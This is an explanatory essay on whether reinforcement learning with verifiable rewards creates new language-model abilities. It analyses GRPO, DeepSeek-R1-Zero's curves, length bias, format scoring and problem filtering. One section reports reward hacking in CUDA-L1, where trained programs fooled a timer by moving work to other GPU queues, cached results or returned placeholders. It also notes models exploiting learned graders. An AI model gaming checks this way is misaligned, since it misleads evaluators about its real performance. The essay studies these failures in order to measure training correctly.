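# Does reinforcement learning give language models new abilities, or are the training curves over-read?

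## What does it mean to say that reinforcement learning gave a model a new ability?

A large language model is a program that continues text. It assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) based on the text so far, draws one, and repeats. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing, a stage called pre-training, which produces the base model. Most developers then train the model further. In reinforcement-learning fine-tuning, or RL, the model produces answers, each answer receives a score, and an algorithm changes the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. When an automatic check provides the score, for example by comparing the final answer with the known one, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.

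RLVR raises scores in mathematics and programming, often by a lot, but researchers disagree about why. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts them into two camps. One holds that RLVR brings out capabilities the model already had from pre-training, and the other that it adds capabilities the base model lacked. The answer matters in practice because if RL only makes existing successes more frequent, the base model limits what RL can achieve, and a developer can estimate that limit beforehand by sampling the base model many times.

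### The training loop

Each training step begins with a batch of problems whose answers are known. The current model writes several complete answers, called rollouts, to each problem. The rollouts differ because the model draws its tokens at random. A checker scores every rollout, and the algorithm slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its probabilities, to make higher-scoring rollouts more probable and lower-scoring ones less probable. The next step starts from the adjusted model. Developers occasionally save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, for later testing. In the pure form of the method, nobody shows the model a worked solution.

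A common algorithm for the update is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). As its name suggests, it grades each rollout against the other rollouts on the same problem. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a software library for such training, gives the central quantity, the advantage:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

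Suppose the model writes eight answers to a problem and two are correct. The correct ones score 1 and the others 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. The update makes the two correct answers more likely and the six wrong ones less likely. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be about +2.65, so the update reinforces a rare correct answer more strongly than a common one.

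If all eight answers to a problem are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. "There is no learning signal whatsoever," Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed DeepSeek's work for *Nature*, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. RL can reinforce only what the model happens to produce, and much of the debate depends on this limit. Still, the model uses the same parameters for every problem, so training on problems it sometimes solves can change its behaviour on one it has never solved, and that problem may start to yield a signal later.

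The algorithm also assigns the advantage to the answer as a whole, so every token in a correct rollout shares the credit, including tokens that were part of a dead end. The last two parts of the algorithm limit how much the model changes. Clipping keeps any single update from going too far, and a penalty, weighted by a coefficient usually written β, discourages drift from a reference copy of the model.

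A training curve is a plot of some quantity against training steps. Hugging Face's GRPO trainer records the average reward, the reward from each scoring rule, the spread of rewards within groups, the average answer length, and the distance from the reference model. Developers usually also plot accuracy on a benchmark, measured at successive checkpoints. The standard accuracy measure is pass@1, the probability that a single sampled answer is correct, averaged over problems.

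### Abrupt and novel

Reports of RL runs often say that an ability "emerged". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the word's definitions, traces it back to George Henry Lewes in 1877. It became common in this field through *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022), which called an ability emergent when larger models have it and smaller ones lack it. Wei and colleagues compared separately trained models of increasing size. For example, on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached about 13 billion parameters, then jumped well above chance. When the scores are plotted against model size, the line stays flat and then rises steeply, which Wei and colleagues called a phase transition.

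That picture combines the idea that the change is abrupt with the idea that the ability is new, meaning absent before. The two appeared together in the scaling plots because the smaller models scored no better than guessing.

In RL, a model's performance can change abruptly without the model gaining a new ability. An RL training curve follows one model over its training steps, so the comparison is with that same model before RL, which can often do part of the task already. Li and Liu (2026) show how such an abrupt change can occur in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*. When a model is trained to the optimum on a reward with a penalty for drifting from the base model, the log-odds of a right answer against a wrong one equal their old value plus the difference in reward divided by β, the strength of the penalty. Suppose the base model already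 solves a problem once in a thousand tries, and the added term grows steadily from zero. The success rate is still only about 5% when the term reaches 4, but about 96% when it reaches 10.

Conversely, a skill that the base model completely lacked might develop gradually over thousands of training steps and produce a smooth curve. The shape of a curve therefore helps show how suddenly performance improved, but it provides very little evidence about whether the skill is new.

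### Four grades of novelty

An ability can be called absent before reinforcement learning only relative to a stated number of attempts, because a language model gives almost every string of tokens some probability above zero. Li and Liu therefore work with "accessible support", the behaviours that a model can produce in practice under a finite budget. Qu (2026) takes the same approach in *Primitives and Paths*. The usual measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over problems.

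With that settled, a gain after RL can be any of four things.

The weakest claim is that RL improved formatting or prompting. The base model works out the right answer but puts it where the checker can't detect it, or keeps writing after it, and RL corrects this. The next claim is sharpening, which means that the base model finds the answer in some attempts but misses it in most, and RL makes the successes frequent. Both are forms of elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability that it already has. A stronger claim is that RL produced a new combination of existing skills. The base model can carry out every operation that a task needs (the atomic skills) but does not combine them into a full solution (the composite skill), and after RL it does. The strongest possible claim is that RL added a skill absent from the base model, which could not carry out at least one of the operations.

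| Grade | What the base model can do | What would show that the gain is of the next grade |
|---|---|---|
| Better formatting or prompting | Matches the trained model once it has a suitable prompt and a checker that tolerates its layout | A gap in pass@1 remains under the best prompt and a tolerant checker |
| Sharpening | Solves the problem in some of many attempts | The trained model solves problems that the base model never solves in a large, stated number of attempts |
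| New combination | Performs each atomic skill on request, but never completes the whole | The base model fails an atomic skill even when given the intermediate result and told which operation to apply |
| Absent skill | Fails at least one atomic skill | (highest grade) |

Qu's own experiment applies these tests to a fully controlled task, which uses two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, turning 48213 into 82134, and G adds three to the first digit, turning 48213 into 78213. Each problem chains two to four operations, including at least one F and one G. Qu gave three small models (one to two billion parameters) different preparatory training, sampled each 64 times on 150 held-out problems, and then ran the same GRPO procedure on all of them.

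Models that had learned only F scored zero both before and after RL. Models that had learned F and G separately, but had never seen them combined, performed each operation almost perfectly but solved none of the 150 problems before RL. After RL, two of these three models still scored zero, while the third, Gemma-3-1B, reached a pass@1 of 48%.

On the tests in the table, Gemma's gain is a new combination. But Qu found in the logs that before RL, this model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes among 128,000 answers were enough for GRPO to work with. With more attempts, then, the same gain looks like sharpening of something the model could already do, but extremely rarely. Whether a gain counts as sharpening or a new combination depends on the number of attempts, so a claim that omits this number can't be classified as either.

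The line above it is no clearer. Some of Qu's models had learned F alone and were then shown 300 worked examples of mixed problems. They failed almost every time when asked to perform G by itself, yet they used G correctly inside some complete solutions, and RL raised their pass@1 from below 1% to between 17% and 40%. Anyone relying on the isolated test would have wrongly concluded that G was absent and that RL had created it. The percentages apply only to these toy problems and very small models, but the same two errors could occur with any problem or model.

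The grades also show that the two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* sides with those who see new capabilities, but it argues for a new combination, in which the model builds complex reasoning out of sub-tasks it could already solve. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) likewise accepts that models may learn through RLVR to compose skills from pre-training, but says the extent to which they can learn completely new ones "remains unclear". Li and Liu use the word "creation" more strictly. They think a reward by itself mostly reweights what the model already produces, and that going further requires changing how candidate answers are generated, such as through search, tools, or rewards for intermediate steps.

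### The claim that started the debate

In January 2025 DeepSeek released a preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), about DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that had learned to reason through RL alone. *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), that September. The team started with its own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and skipped the usual fine-tuning on worked examples because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might narrow the model's exploration. It then ran GRPO with two equally weighted rewards, one for a correct final answer and one for placing the reasoning between designated tags. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 problems with 16 rollouts per problem, for a total of about 5.3 million answers.

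Its best-known curve tracks accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. Accuracy with a single answer (pass@1) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and taking the most common of several answers raised accuracy to 86.7%. The average answer grew longer throughout the run, with a jump at step 8,200, when the team doubled the maximum length. In the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the team counted ten words that it took as signs of reflection, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", and found that they became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly occurred early in the run and spiked after step 8,000.

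In one well-known transcript, an intermediate checkpoint was solving an equation with nested square roots. It squared both sides twice, got a fourth-degree polynomial, and broke off with "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started again from the original equation. Guo and colleagues present this as a distinct change in how the model reasons, and as an aha moment for themselves. But after the interruption the model squares both sides just as before, and the printed excerpt ends without the model identifying an error or reaching an answer. Experiments are needed to establish whether such phrases accompany real self-correction, because one transcript is not enough.

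In their abstract, Guo and colleagues describe the "emergent development of advanced reasoning patterns" and name self-reflection, verification and dynamic strategy adaptation. Elsewhere they write of "self-evolution" and of a model that "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies". On the scale of grades, that sounds like at least a new combination. Their conclusion is more modest. They write that the results show that "pre-trained checkpoints inherently have substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks", and that self-verification and reflection only "seemed to emerge organically". Someone who thinks reinforcement learning only elicits abilities the model already had could agree with the first of those statements.

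DeepSeek's team reduced the human-like descriptions of the model in response to the referees, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Many remained, including "thinking time" for the length of an answer. After publication, Kambhampati told Science News that he still found the outputs over-anthropomorphised, and that he thought it strange to reward a model only for its final answers and then assume it had learned something about the process.

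The AIME curve is not enough to tell which reading is right. The base model scores 15.6%, so it already solves some of the problems some of the time, and part of the rise could be sharpening. Pass@1 does not show how many of the other problems it could have solved with more attempts. The team's own account of the base model also leans toward sharpening. The model's pre-training data included a great deal of mathematics and code, along with web pages containing answers written by OpenAI's models, and the team says in the supplement that this exposure gave the model "plausible solution candidates" for RL to select from and improve. The team had first tried two smaller base models, one with 7 billion parameters, and neither made meaningful progress on AIME.

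The supplement also has a result that points the other way. To check whether the gains depended on the base model having been trained on the output of earlier reasoning models, the team ran RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model released in August 2024, before OpenAI's first reasoning model. After RL it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version its makers had tuned to follow instructions. So the gains do not depend on that kind of training. But the comparison is with a differently tuned model. To tell which grade of novelty the gain belongs to, we would need the score of Qwen2-Math-7B itself before RL, in one attempt or in many.

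## What can make a training curve rise without a new ability?

Besides the model, a point on a training curve depends on the problems, the limit on answer length, the answer format the checker requires, and the checker itself. If one of these changes during a run, or if the model learns to satisfy the checker in an unintended way, the curve can rise without any improvement in the skill it is supposed to measure. A detail of the training algorithm can also push up curves of answer length.

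Each of these causes is fairly easy to check for. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's run is a good one to try the checks on, since its developers published most of the settings.

### Settings that change during the run

Guo and colleagues state in their Methods that they capped answers at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200 and at 65,536 tokens afterwards, and that performance and answer length both jumped at that step "as a result". So a substantial jump in DeepSeek's best-known curve has a cause outside the model, which the team disclosed. In the main text, however, they write that the steady growth in length was "driven only by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". That can't be true of the jump, though it may be true of the gradual growth before step 8,200.

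A higher length limit can raise accuracy in two ways. The first is immediate. When an answer reaches the limit, the model has to stop, usually before stating a result, and the checker marks the answer wrong. If 10% of answers hit the limit and half of those would have ended correctly with more room, doubling the limit adds up to five percentage points to accuracy without any change to the model.

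The second way is slower and involves real learning. Under the old limit, RL penalised every answer that was cut off, including those on the right track, which taught the model to keep its answers short. Raising the limit removes much of that pressure, so the model can learn to use the extra space. The jump in DeepSeek's AIME scores could be a mixture of both effects if the tests used the same limit as training, but only the second could have contributed if the test limit stayed fixed throughout.

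When a curve jumps after the limit on answer length is raised, a developer can check whether the model gained an ability or only had more room by testing two checkpoints under both the old and new limits, one saved just before the change and one from a few hundred steps later. If the earlier checkpoint gains as much from the longer limit as the curve jumped, the extra room explains the jump. Reporting the share of answers that hit the limit at each checkpoint also helps.

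In DeepSeek's run, the team also replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps, which reset the measured distance to zero each time. After the first replacement, the distance no longer showed how far the model had moved from the base model, so a low value late in the run would not mean that RL had changed the model only slightly.

Settings that rarely appear on a plot can have a large effect on scores. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained the model GLM4 9B to write short Python programs and scored it by the share of unit tests its programs passed. When they stopped the model from drawing its least likely tokens during training (the last 5% of probability), its best score fell from 0.905 to 0.817. If a developer changed such a setting halfway through a run, the curve could shift by several points, and a reader who didn't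 know about the change might well attribute the shift to the model's ability.

### Longer answers

Researchers often take growing answer length as a sign that a model is learning to reason. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that the usual form of GRPO itself causes part of this growth.

This form divides each answer's advantage by the answer's length:

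weight on each token = advantage / number of tokens in the answer

If a wrong answer has an advantage of −1 and 500 tokens, each token gets −1/500, or −0.002. If another wrong answer has the same advantage but 5,000 tokens, each token gets −0.0002, a tenth of the penalty.

Dividing by length matters because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. Without the division, the update would apply the full −1 to every term in the sum, whatever the answer's length. With the division, RL suppresses short failures more strongly than long ones, so the wrong answers that remain tend to be long. The effect is reversed for correct answers. A correct answer of 500 tokens gets ten times as much reinforcement per token as one of 5,000, which favours short answers.

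If long answers fail more often than short ones, an unbiased update would discourage them. Dividing by answer length removes most of that discouragement, though it doesn't reward length itself. The effect is recognisable because the excess length should appear mainly in wrong answers.

Liu and colleagues call their corrected algorithm Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". It divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed, instead of by the answer's length, so tokens in long and short answers carry the same weight. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, because that division gives extra weight to problems the model almost always or almost never solves. In a group of eight answers, GRPO gives a single correct answer an advantage of +2.65, but gives each of two correct answers +1.73. With Dr. GRPO, these advantages are much closer together,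 at +0.875 and +0.75.

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, using competition mathematics problems. At first, answer length and reward rose together under both algorithms. Later, when the reward was improving more slowly, GRPO's answers kept getting longer, while Dr. GRPO kept length under control. On five test benchmarks, Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter, and its accuracy did not suffer. A comparison on a Llama model with extra mathematical pre-training gave similar results. Some of the growth in length therefore remains after the correction and may well be useful, but the part that continues after the reward has levelled off looks like an artefact.

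Liu and colleagues also inspected five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm, and found that all of them divide by answer length, although PPO's formula does not. Several groups had reproduced the growth in length with PPO, and the bias weakens the independent confirmation their results seemed to provide.

It is less clear that this bias affected DeepSeek-R1-Zero itself. The GRPO formula that Guo and colleagues print in *Nature* treats each answer as a unit and shows no division by length. The code may differ from the printed formula, as it does in the PPO implementations, so the bias is better established for the replications than for the original run. The choice of algorithm can also affect length. In the supplement, Guo and colleagues note that PPO usually applies its drift penalty at every token, so the total grows with the answer and may hold length down. GRPO avoids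 this by handling the penalty separately. Two teams using different algorithms could therefore train the same model on the same problems and get different length curves.

Answers can also shorten while scores improve. In Plesner and colleagues' programming runs, Qwen3 8B's score rose from 0.487 to 0.884 and GLM4 9B's from 0.609 to 0.884, while the median answer length of both fell. They used the version of GRPO that divides by length, so something else must have outweighed its length bias. Early in training, the models wrote long and sometimes repetitive reasoning, and some answers reached the 4,096-token limit before giving a result. Shorter answers were more likely to finish. But Plesner and colleagues did not measure how many answers were cut off, so they can't say how much of the gain came from finishing and how much from better programming.

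Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, varied answer length by training many versions of three small models with penalties of different strengths on long answers, keeping the rest of the training set-up as similar as possible. In many of their comparisons, accuracy rose with average length up to a point, then levelled off or fell. For example, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base with a length penalty scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with answers of about 6,600 tokens, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with answers averaging over 12,000 tokens. For Qwen3-1.7B, however, the version without a penalty did as well as the best of the others, or slightly better.

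Nohara and colleagues also found a benefit to longer reasoning when they sampled many answers to each problem and checked whether the most common one was correct. As reasoning got longer, this measure kept improving even where pass@1 had stalled or declined, though individual attempts also became more scattered. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 40% of its attempts and spreads the rest over dozens of different wrong answers. Its most common answer is right, but its pass@1 on that problem is only 40%.

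Response length alone is poor evidence of a new ability. It can rise when answers improve, when they get worse or when the training update is biased, and it can fall during a large gain. A length curve is more informative if the developer plots right and wrong answers separately, shows how many were cut off, and repeats the run with an algorithm that doesn't divide by length.

### Right answers in the wrong format

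A strict checker accepts a correct answer only if it is in the required place, such as inside a box or between two tags, while a lenient checker accepts it wherever the model put it. The two can give very different scores for the same run.

Suppose a model answers the same 100 questions before and after RL, and gets 40 right each time. Half of the right answers are in the required format before RL, and all of them are afterwards.

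| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 40 | 40 |
| Right answers in the required format | 20 | 40 |
| Strict score | 20% | 40% |
| Lenient score | 40% | 40% |

The strict score doubles, although the model solves no more questions than before. In general:

strict score = share of answers that are right × share of right answers in the required format

This also makes it possible to divide up a mixed gain. If the strict score triples from 20% to 60% while the second factor goes from 50% to 100%, formatting accounts for a factor of 2 and correctness for a factor of 1.5. A developer needs only to score the same saved answers twice at every checkpoint, once strictly and once leniently. (Some later experiments measure this split in real models.)

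RL tends to teach formatting early because the signal is easy to get. Even on a problem the model never solves, a format reward gives GRPO a training signal, because answers that follow the format score higher than those that don't.

DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training rewarded both accuracy and format. If each reward is worth one point, a model that goes from never using the required tags to always using them raises its average reward from 0.2 to 1.2, even if it still answers only 20% of questions correctly. The AIME curve shows accuracy alone, so it doesn't include the format reward. But the checker had to find a final answer before it could mark it correct, so some of the climb from 15.6% may have come from answers becoming easier to find. Measuring how much would require scoring the base model's answers leniently.

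Plesner and colleagues came close to isolating the effect of a format signal. In one set of runs, they reversed all the test results for each group of answers with 50% probability, so that on average the results gave no information about which programs were correct. They kept a penalty for failing to put the program in a marked code block. The best checkpoints of four such runs averaged 0.60, compared with 0.49 before training. This suggests that a format signal alone can raise scores, but picking the best checkpoint from each run exaggerates the gain, and the average had fallen to about 0.35 late in training.

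The prompt can create a similar illusion by lowering the starting score. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model that Alibaba trained heavily on mathematics, averaged 7.9% on five benchmarks when Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek's prompt template, and 33.1% when they gave it the question alone. With a suitable set of training problems, RL raised the average to about 40% from either starting score, which is a fivefold increase with the template but only about a fifth without it. Liu and colleagues conclude that the template destroys ability that RL then rebuilds.

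Lenient scoring can go wrong too. A checker that accepts the right number anywhere in the text will give credit to a model that lists several candidates without giving one as final. A checker that compares characters can reject correct answers. Plesner and colleagues give the example of 1/e² − 1/6, which such a checker would reject if the stored solution were (6 − e²)/(6e²), although the two are equal. A model could gain points under that checker just by learning to write fractions in the answer key's format. A reasonable compromise is to take the last answer the model gives as final, test it for mathematical equality, and have a person read a sample of the cases where the strict and lenient checkers disagree.

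### Training problems that come and go

GRPO gets no signal about correctness from a problem that the model always or never solves, so developers often drop such problems. Nohara and colleagues based their set-up on DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Yu and colleagues published in 2025. In DAPO's dynamic sampling, the model answers more problems than the batch needs, and the algorithm discards those with all answers right or all answers wrong, continuing until the batch is full. This is a sensible way to avoid wasted updates, but if the developer computes "training accuracy" from the filtered batch, the average covers only the problems that were kept.

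Filtering out the problems a model always or never solves can raise its training curve. If a model never solves 50 of 100 problems, solves 40 others 30% of the time, and always solves the remaining 10, its accuracy over all 100 is 22%. Filtering leaves only the 40 intermediate problems, on which its accuracy is 30%. Switching on the filter halfway through a run would therefore raise the curve by eight points without any change in the model.

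The filter can also hide progress. Suppose the model learns to solve 20 of the 40 intermediate problems every time, and its success rate on the other problems doesn't change. Accuracy over all 100 problems rises from 22% to 36%. But the filter drops those 20 problems from the average, so the filtered curve stays at 30%, the model's success rate on the 20 intermediate problems that remain.

The filter also distorts recorded accuracy on hard problems, in a subtler way. Suppose the model solves a problem 1% of the time and writes 16 answers. The chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. The other 85% of the time, all 16 are wrong and the filter removes the problem. When the problem is kept, at least one answer in 16 is right, so its recorded accuracy is at least 6.25% and averages about 6.7%, almost seven times the model's actual accuracy on it.

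Training accuracy also rises if a developer starts with hard problems and mixes in easier ones later. Repeating problems can have a similar effect, because accuracy on them can keep rising after accuracy on unseen problems has stalled. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps covered its problems about 1.6 times, so from roughly step 6,500 the model was working on problems it had already been trained on.

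Testing every checkpoint on the same held-out problems, with no filtering, prevents a changing set of problems from affecting the curve. It also helps to record training accuracy before filtering, and how many problems the filter removes as too easy and as too hard. Each point on DeepSeek's AIME curve uses the same contest, so a changing set of problems can't explain its rise.

### Graders that reward the wrong thing

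If the grader has a flaw, some answers will accidentally score higher than they should, and training will make those answers more common. The reward curve then rises because the model is learning to exploit the flaw, which researchers call reward hacking.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) documented a case of this in their own work in *CUDA-L1*. They trained a model to speed up programs for graphics processors, using the 250 tasks in the KernelBench benchmark. The reward was the running time of a reference program divided by that of the model's program. They reported an average speed-up of 17.7 times and a maximum of 449 times.

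A graphics processor can handle several queues of work at once, but KernelBench timed only the main one. Some of the model's programs moved work to additional queues, so the timer stopped before the work was finished. Li and colleagues found that 82 of the 250 programs did this, and they attribute the apparent speed-up of about 18 times to it. When they changed the timer to wait for every queue, the average speed-up fell to 3.12 times and the maximum to 120 times. The median was 1.42 times, so a typical program ran about 40% faster than the reference, and a few very large gains pulled up the average.

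In the revised results, RL still improved the programs, but by far less than the first figures suggested, and on the same tasks the team had used for training. Before RL, the model already had an average speed-up of 1.36 and a median of 1.09 from preparatory training.

An outside tester raised further objections on the Hugging Face discussion page for *CUDA-L1*. Some of the model's programs used standard software features that the reference programs could have used too, so part of the speed-up came from comparing them with weak reference programs. The tester corrected for this and for the timing errors on five randomly chosen problems and found speed-ups below 1.5 times. The team replied that it had fixed the timing and added stronger comparisons. The median speed-up was 1.20 times against reference programs that used CUDA graphs, one of those standard features.

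Programs also exploited weak points other than the timer. Some reduced the size of the task, and others stored earlier results and returned them when a new input occupied the same place in memory. Users on GitHub found programs that returned a placeholder and did the calculation only when the checker read the result, after the clock had stopped. The model arguably learned each of these tricks during RL, but labelling the curve "speed-up" would still misdescribe what it learned.

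Rewards can also mislead when the grader is a language model. Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with a model that predicted whether each program would pass. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the reward kept rising, but the score on real tests peaked early at 0.704 and ended at 0.652. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the real score reached 0.871 and stayed close to that. A rising reward can therefore accompany a falling real score, but the comparison doesn't prove that the trained model exploited the smaller judge. There was only one run with each judge, and the judge scored the training problems while the real tests scored separate validation problems.

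Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek avoided learned graders when training R1-Zero because they had seen models exploit such graders in long runs. To limit this reward hacking in the later DeepSeek-R1, they used rewards based on human preferences only for the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in its last RL stage. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, which a program can check reliably, so a faulty grader is unlikely to explain the AIME curve.

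The basic control is to score answers with a separate grader that is not used in training. If the training reward rises but this grader's score does not, the developer should read the highest-scoring answers before claiming any gain. Li and colleagues have since built a version of this check into training. When the reward jumps, a separate model inspects the new program and compares it with the three most similar known exploits.

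## When is a sudden jump in the curve a real transition?

Some curves jump even when the length limit, the checker and the problem set stay fixed, but these jumps may still have an ordinary explanation. An all-or-nothing score can make steady improvement look sudden. Successes can also stay rare for most of an RL run, then become common within a few updates.

### All-or-nothing scores

A 20-step task might earn credit only if every step is right. If each step succeeds independently with the same probability, the success rate on the whole task is that probability raised to the 20th power.

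| Success on each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

A model that improves steadily from 80% to 99% per step looks useless at first and then suddenly competent.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, used this arithmetic to explain the jumps that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. They assumed that a model's chance p of getting each token right rises smoothly with its size. Accuracy on an answer of L tokens is then about p^L, which bends sharply upward, while the expected number of wrong tokens, about L(1 − p), falls smoothly.

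"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" scored the same GPT-3 family outputs on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition in two ways. Accuracy jumped with model size on answers of four or five digits, but token edit distance, which counts the tokens that need changing, improved smoothly. The paper also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities other researchers had claimed on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under just two metrics: exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives full credit if the right option gets the highest probability.

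Small test sets make the effect worse. A model with a 0.1% success rate will usually score zero on 100 problems with one attempt at each. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test problems, even the smallest GPT-3 models scored above chance.

The same arithmetic can be applied to DeepSeek-R1-Zero. If a typical AIME solution had 20 independent steps, the rise from 15.6% to 77.9% would correspond to per-step success rising from about 91% to 99%. This is only an illustration, because real steps are not independent and a model that catches its own mistakes can recover from a bad one. The gain is still real, since anyone who needs the whole answer is much better off, but better per-step success could explain it without a sudden change inside the model.

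The main reply is that some jumps remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested pre-training checkpoints on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. It replaced accuracy with two other metrics: the probability the model assigned to the correct option, and the Brier score, a squared error on the model's probabilities. Both metrics are continuous, and both still had a turning point once the pre-training loss fell below a certain value.

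Repeating training with different random seeds provides another kind of evidence. In one experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) made 80 copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model, re-initialised the top of each with a different seed, and continued training them on news text with 10% MMLU questions. The copies fell into two groups, one with accuracy near 0% and one at or above the 25% expected from guessing. The split remained when they measured a continuous loss instead of accuracy, so thresholds in the scoring can't explain it.

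But the group near 0% had failed to learn the multiple-choice format. Although the jump between the groups is real, much of it comes from learning that format, which is the weakest of the four grades of novelty. An ability can therefore pass the metric test without being new.

The choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models. That seems right, so each jump needs its own check. For RL, this means scoring the saved answers at every checkpoint with something finer than right or wrong, such as the share of correct intermediate steps or the probability the model gives to a known correct solution.

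### Plateaus that RL produces by itself

In RLVR, the all-or-nothing score is also the reward, so it affects how the model learns as well as the shape of the training curve.

Suppose a model chooses between a right answer, worth 1, and a wrong answer, worth 0. A single parameter θ sets the probability p of the right answer through the usual S-shaped curve, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), whose slope is

dp/dθ = p(1 − p)

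The average reward is p. Plain policy gradient, the basic form of RL, moves θ in the direction that raises the average reward, at a speed equal to the slope:

dθ/dt = p(1 − p)

Multiplying the two gives the speed at which the success rate itself changes:

dp/dt = (dp/dθ) × (dθ/dt) = p²(1 − p)²

One factor of p arises because the model must produce the right answer before RL can reinforce it. The other comes from the flat lower end of the S-curve, where a change in θ barely moves the probability. Together, the two factors make the speed about one millionth when p is 0.001.

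Solving the equation shows that the success rate takes about 1,000 time units to rise from 0.1% to 10%, and about 27 more to reach 90%. On a plot, the model seems to learn nothing for the first 97% of that time and then master the problem. The plateau's length in time units is roughly one divided by the starting success rate, so a model that starts at one in 10,000 stays on the plateau for about 10,000 units and then improves just as fast.

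The model gains no new ability at take-off. From the start, it could give the right answer once in a thousand tries, and the same rule applied throughout. The success rate rises even during the apparent plateau, doubling to 0.2% by time 500 and reaching 1% by time 900. A developer who samples 10,000 answers at each checkpoint would see this rise, but one who samples 16 would probably miss it and report the take-off as a new ability.

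In *Ray Interference*, Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019) derived this kind of equation for two tasks that share a parameter. They traced the plateaus to the way an RL system generates its own training data, since an incompetent system produces few examples worth learning from. Supervised learning, which shows the model the right answer every time, removes one factor of p from the equation. They also found that sharing can produce a staircase-shaped curve, because progress on one task lowers performance on the others and the system learns them one after another. In their runs with eight tasks, each plateau lasted far longer than the one before.

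GRPO shortens the plateau. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed that dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards multiplies the average update by 1/√(p(1 − p)), if the groups are very large. The equation becomes

dp/dt = (p(1 − p))^(3/2)

The exponent falls from 2 to 3/2, and the plateau shortens from about 1,000 units to 58. The benefit is smaller with groups of realistic size. If the model writes M answers to a problem and the success rate p is far below 1/M, most groups contain no correct answer and provide no training signal. According to Davis and Recht's formula, the multiplier then cannot exceed about √(M − 1). For groups of 16, as in DeepSeek's run, that limit is 3.9, whereas the large-group formula would give 32 at a success rate of 0.1%. For the rarest successes, the multiplier is nearly constant, so the exponent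 returns to 2.

| Training method | Time from 0.1% to 10% | Time from 10% to 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | 5 | 13 |
| Plain policy gradient | 1,000 | 27 |
| GRPO, very large groups | 58 | 11 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 260 | 11 |

The size of a time unit depends on the learning rate, so the useful comparison is between the two columns. With GRPO and groups of 16, the plateau is still more than 20 times as long as the climb.

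Longer tasks lengthen the wait before improvement. In *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines*, Patel, Confavreux and colleagues (2026) studied a simple model that makes a series of yes-or-no decisions and gets a reward only if all of them are right. A model that starts by guessing earns a reward on average once in 64 attempts when there are 6 decisions, and once in 4,096 when there are 12. RL produced a plateau followed by rapid improvement, while supervised training on each decision made progress immediately. Some supervised training before RL shortened the plateau, both in this model and in OLMo-2 1B, a small language model that Patel and colleagues trained on school mathematics problems.

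Strongly learned wrong behavior has a similar effect. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) first trained a small network to label images of digits wrongly, then gave it 10,000 steps of plain policy gradient to learn the right labels. The longer the initial training had lasted, the more errors remained at the end. The length of a plateau therefore depends partly on how strongly the model had learned its earlier behavior.

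### Easy problems that make hard ones learnable

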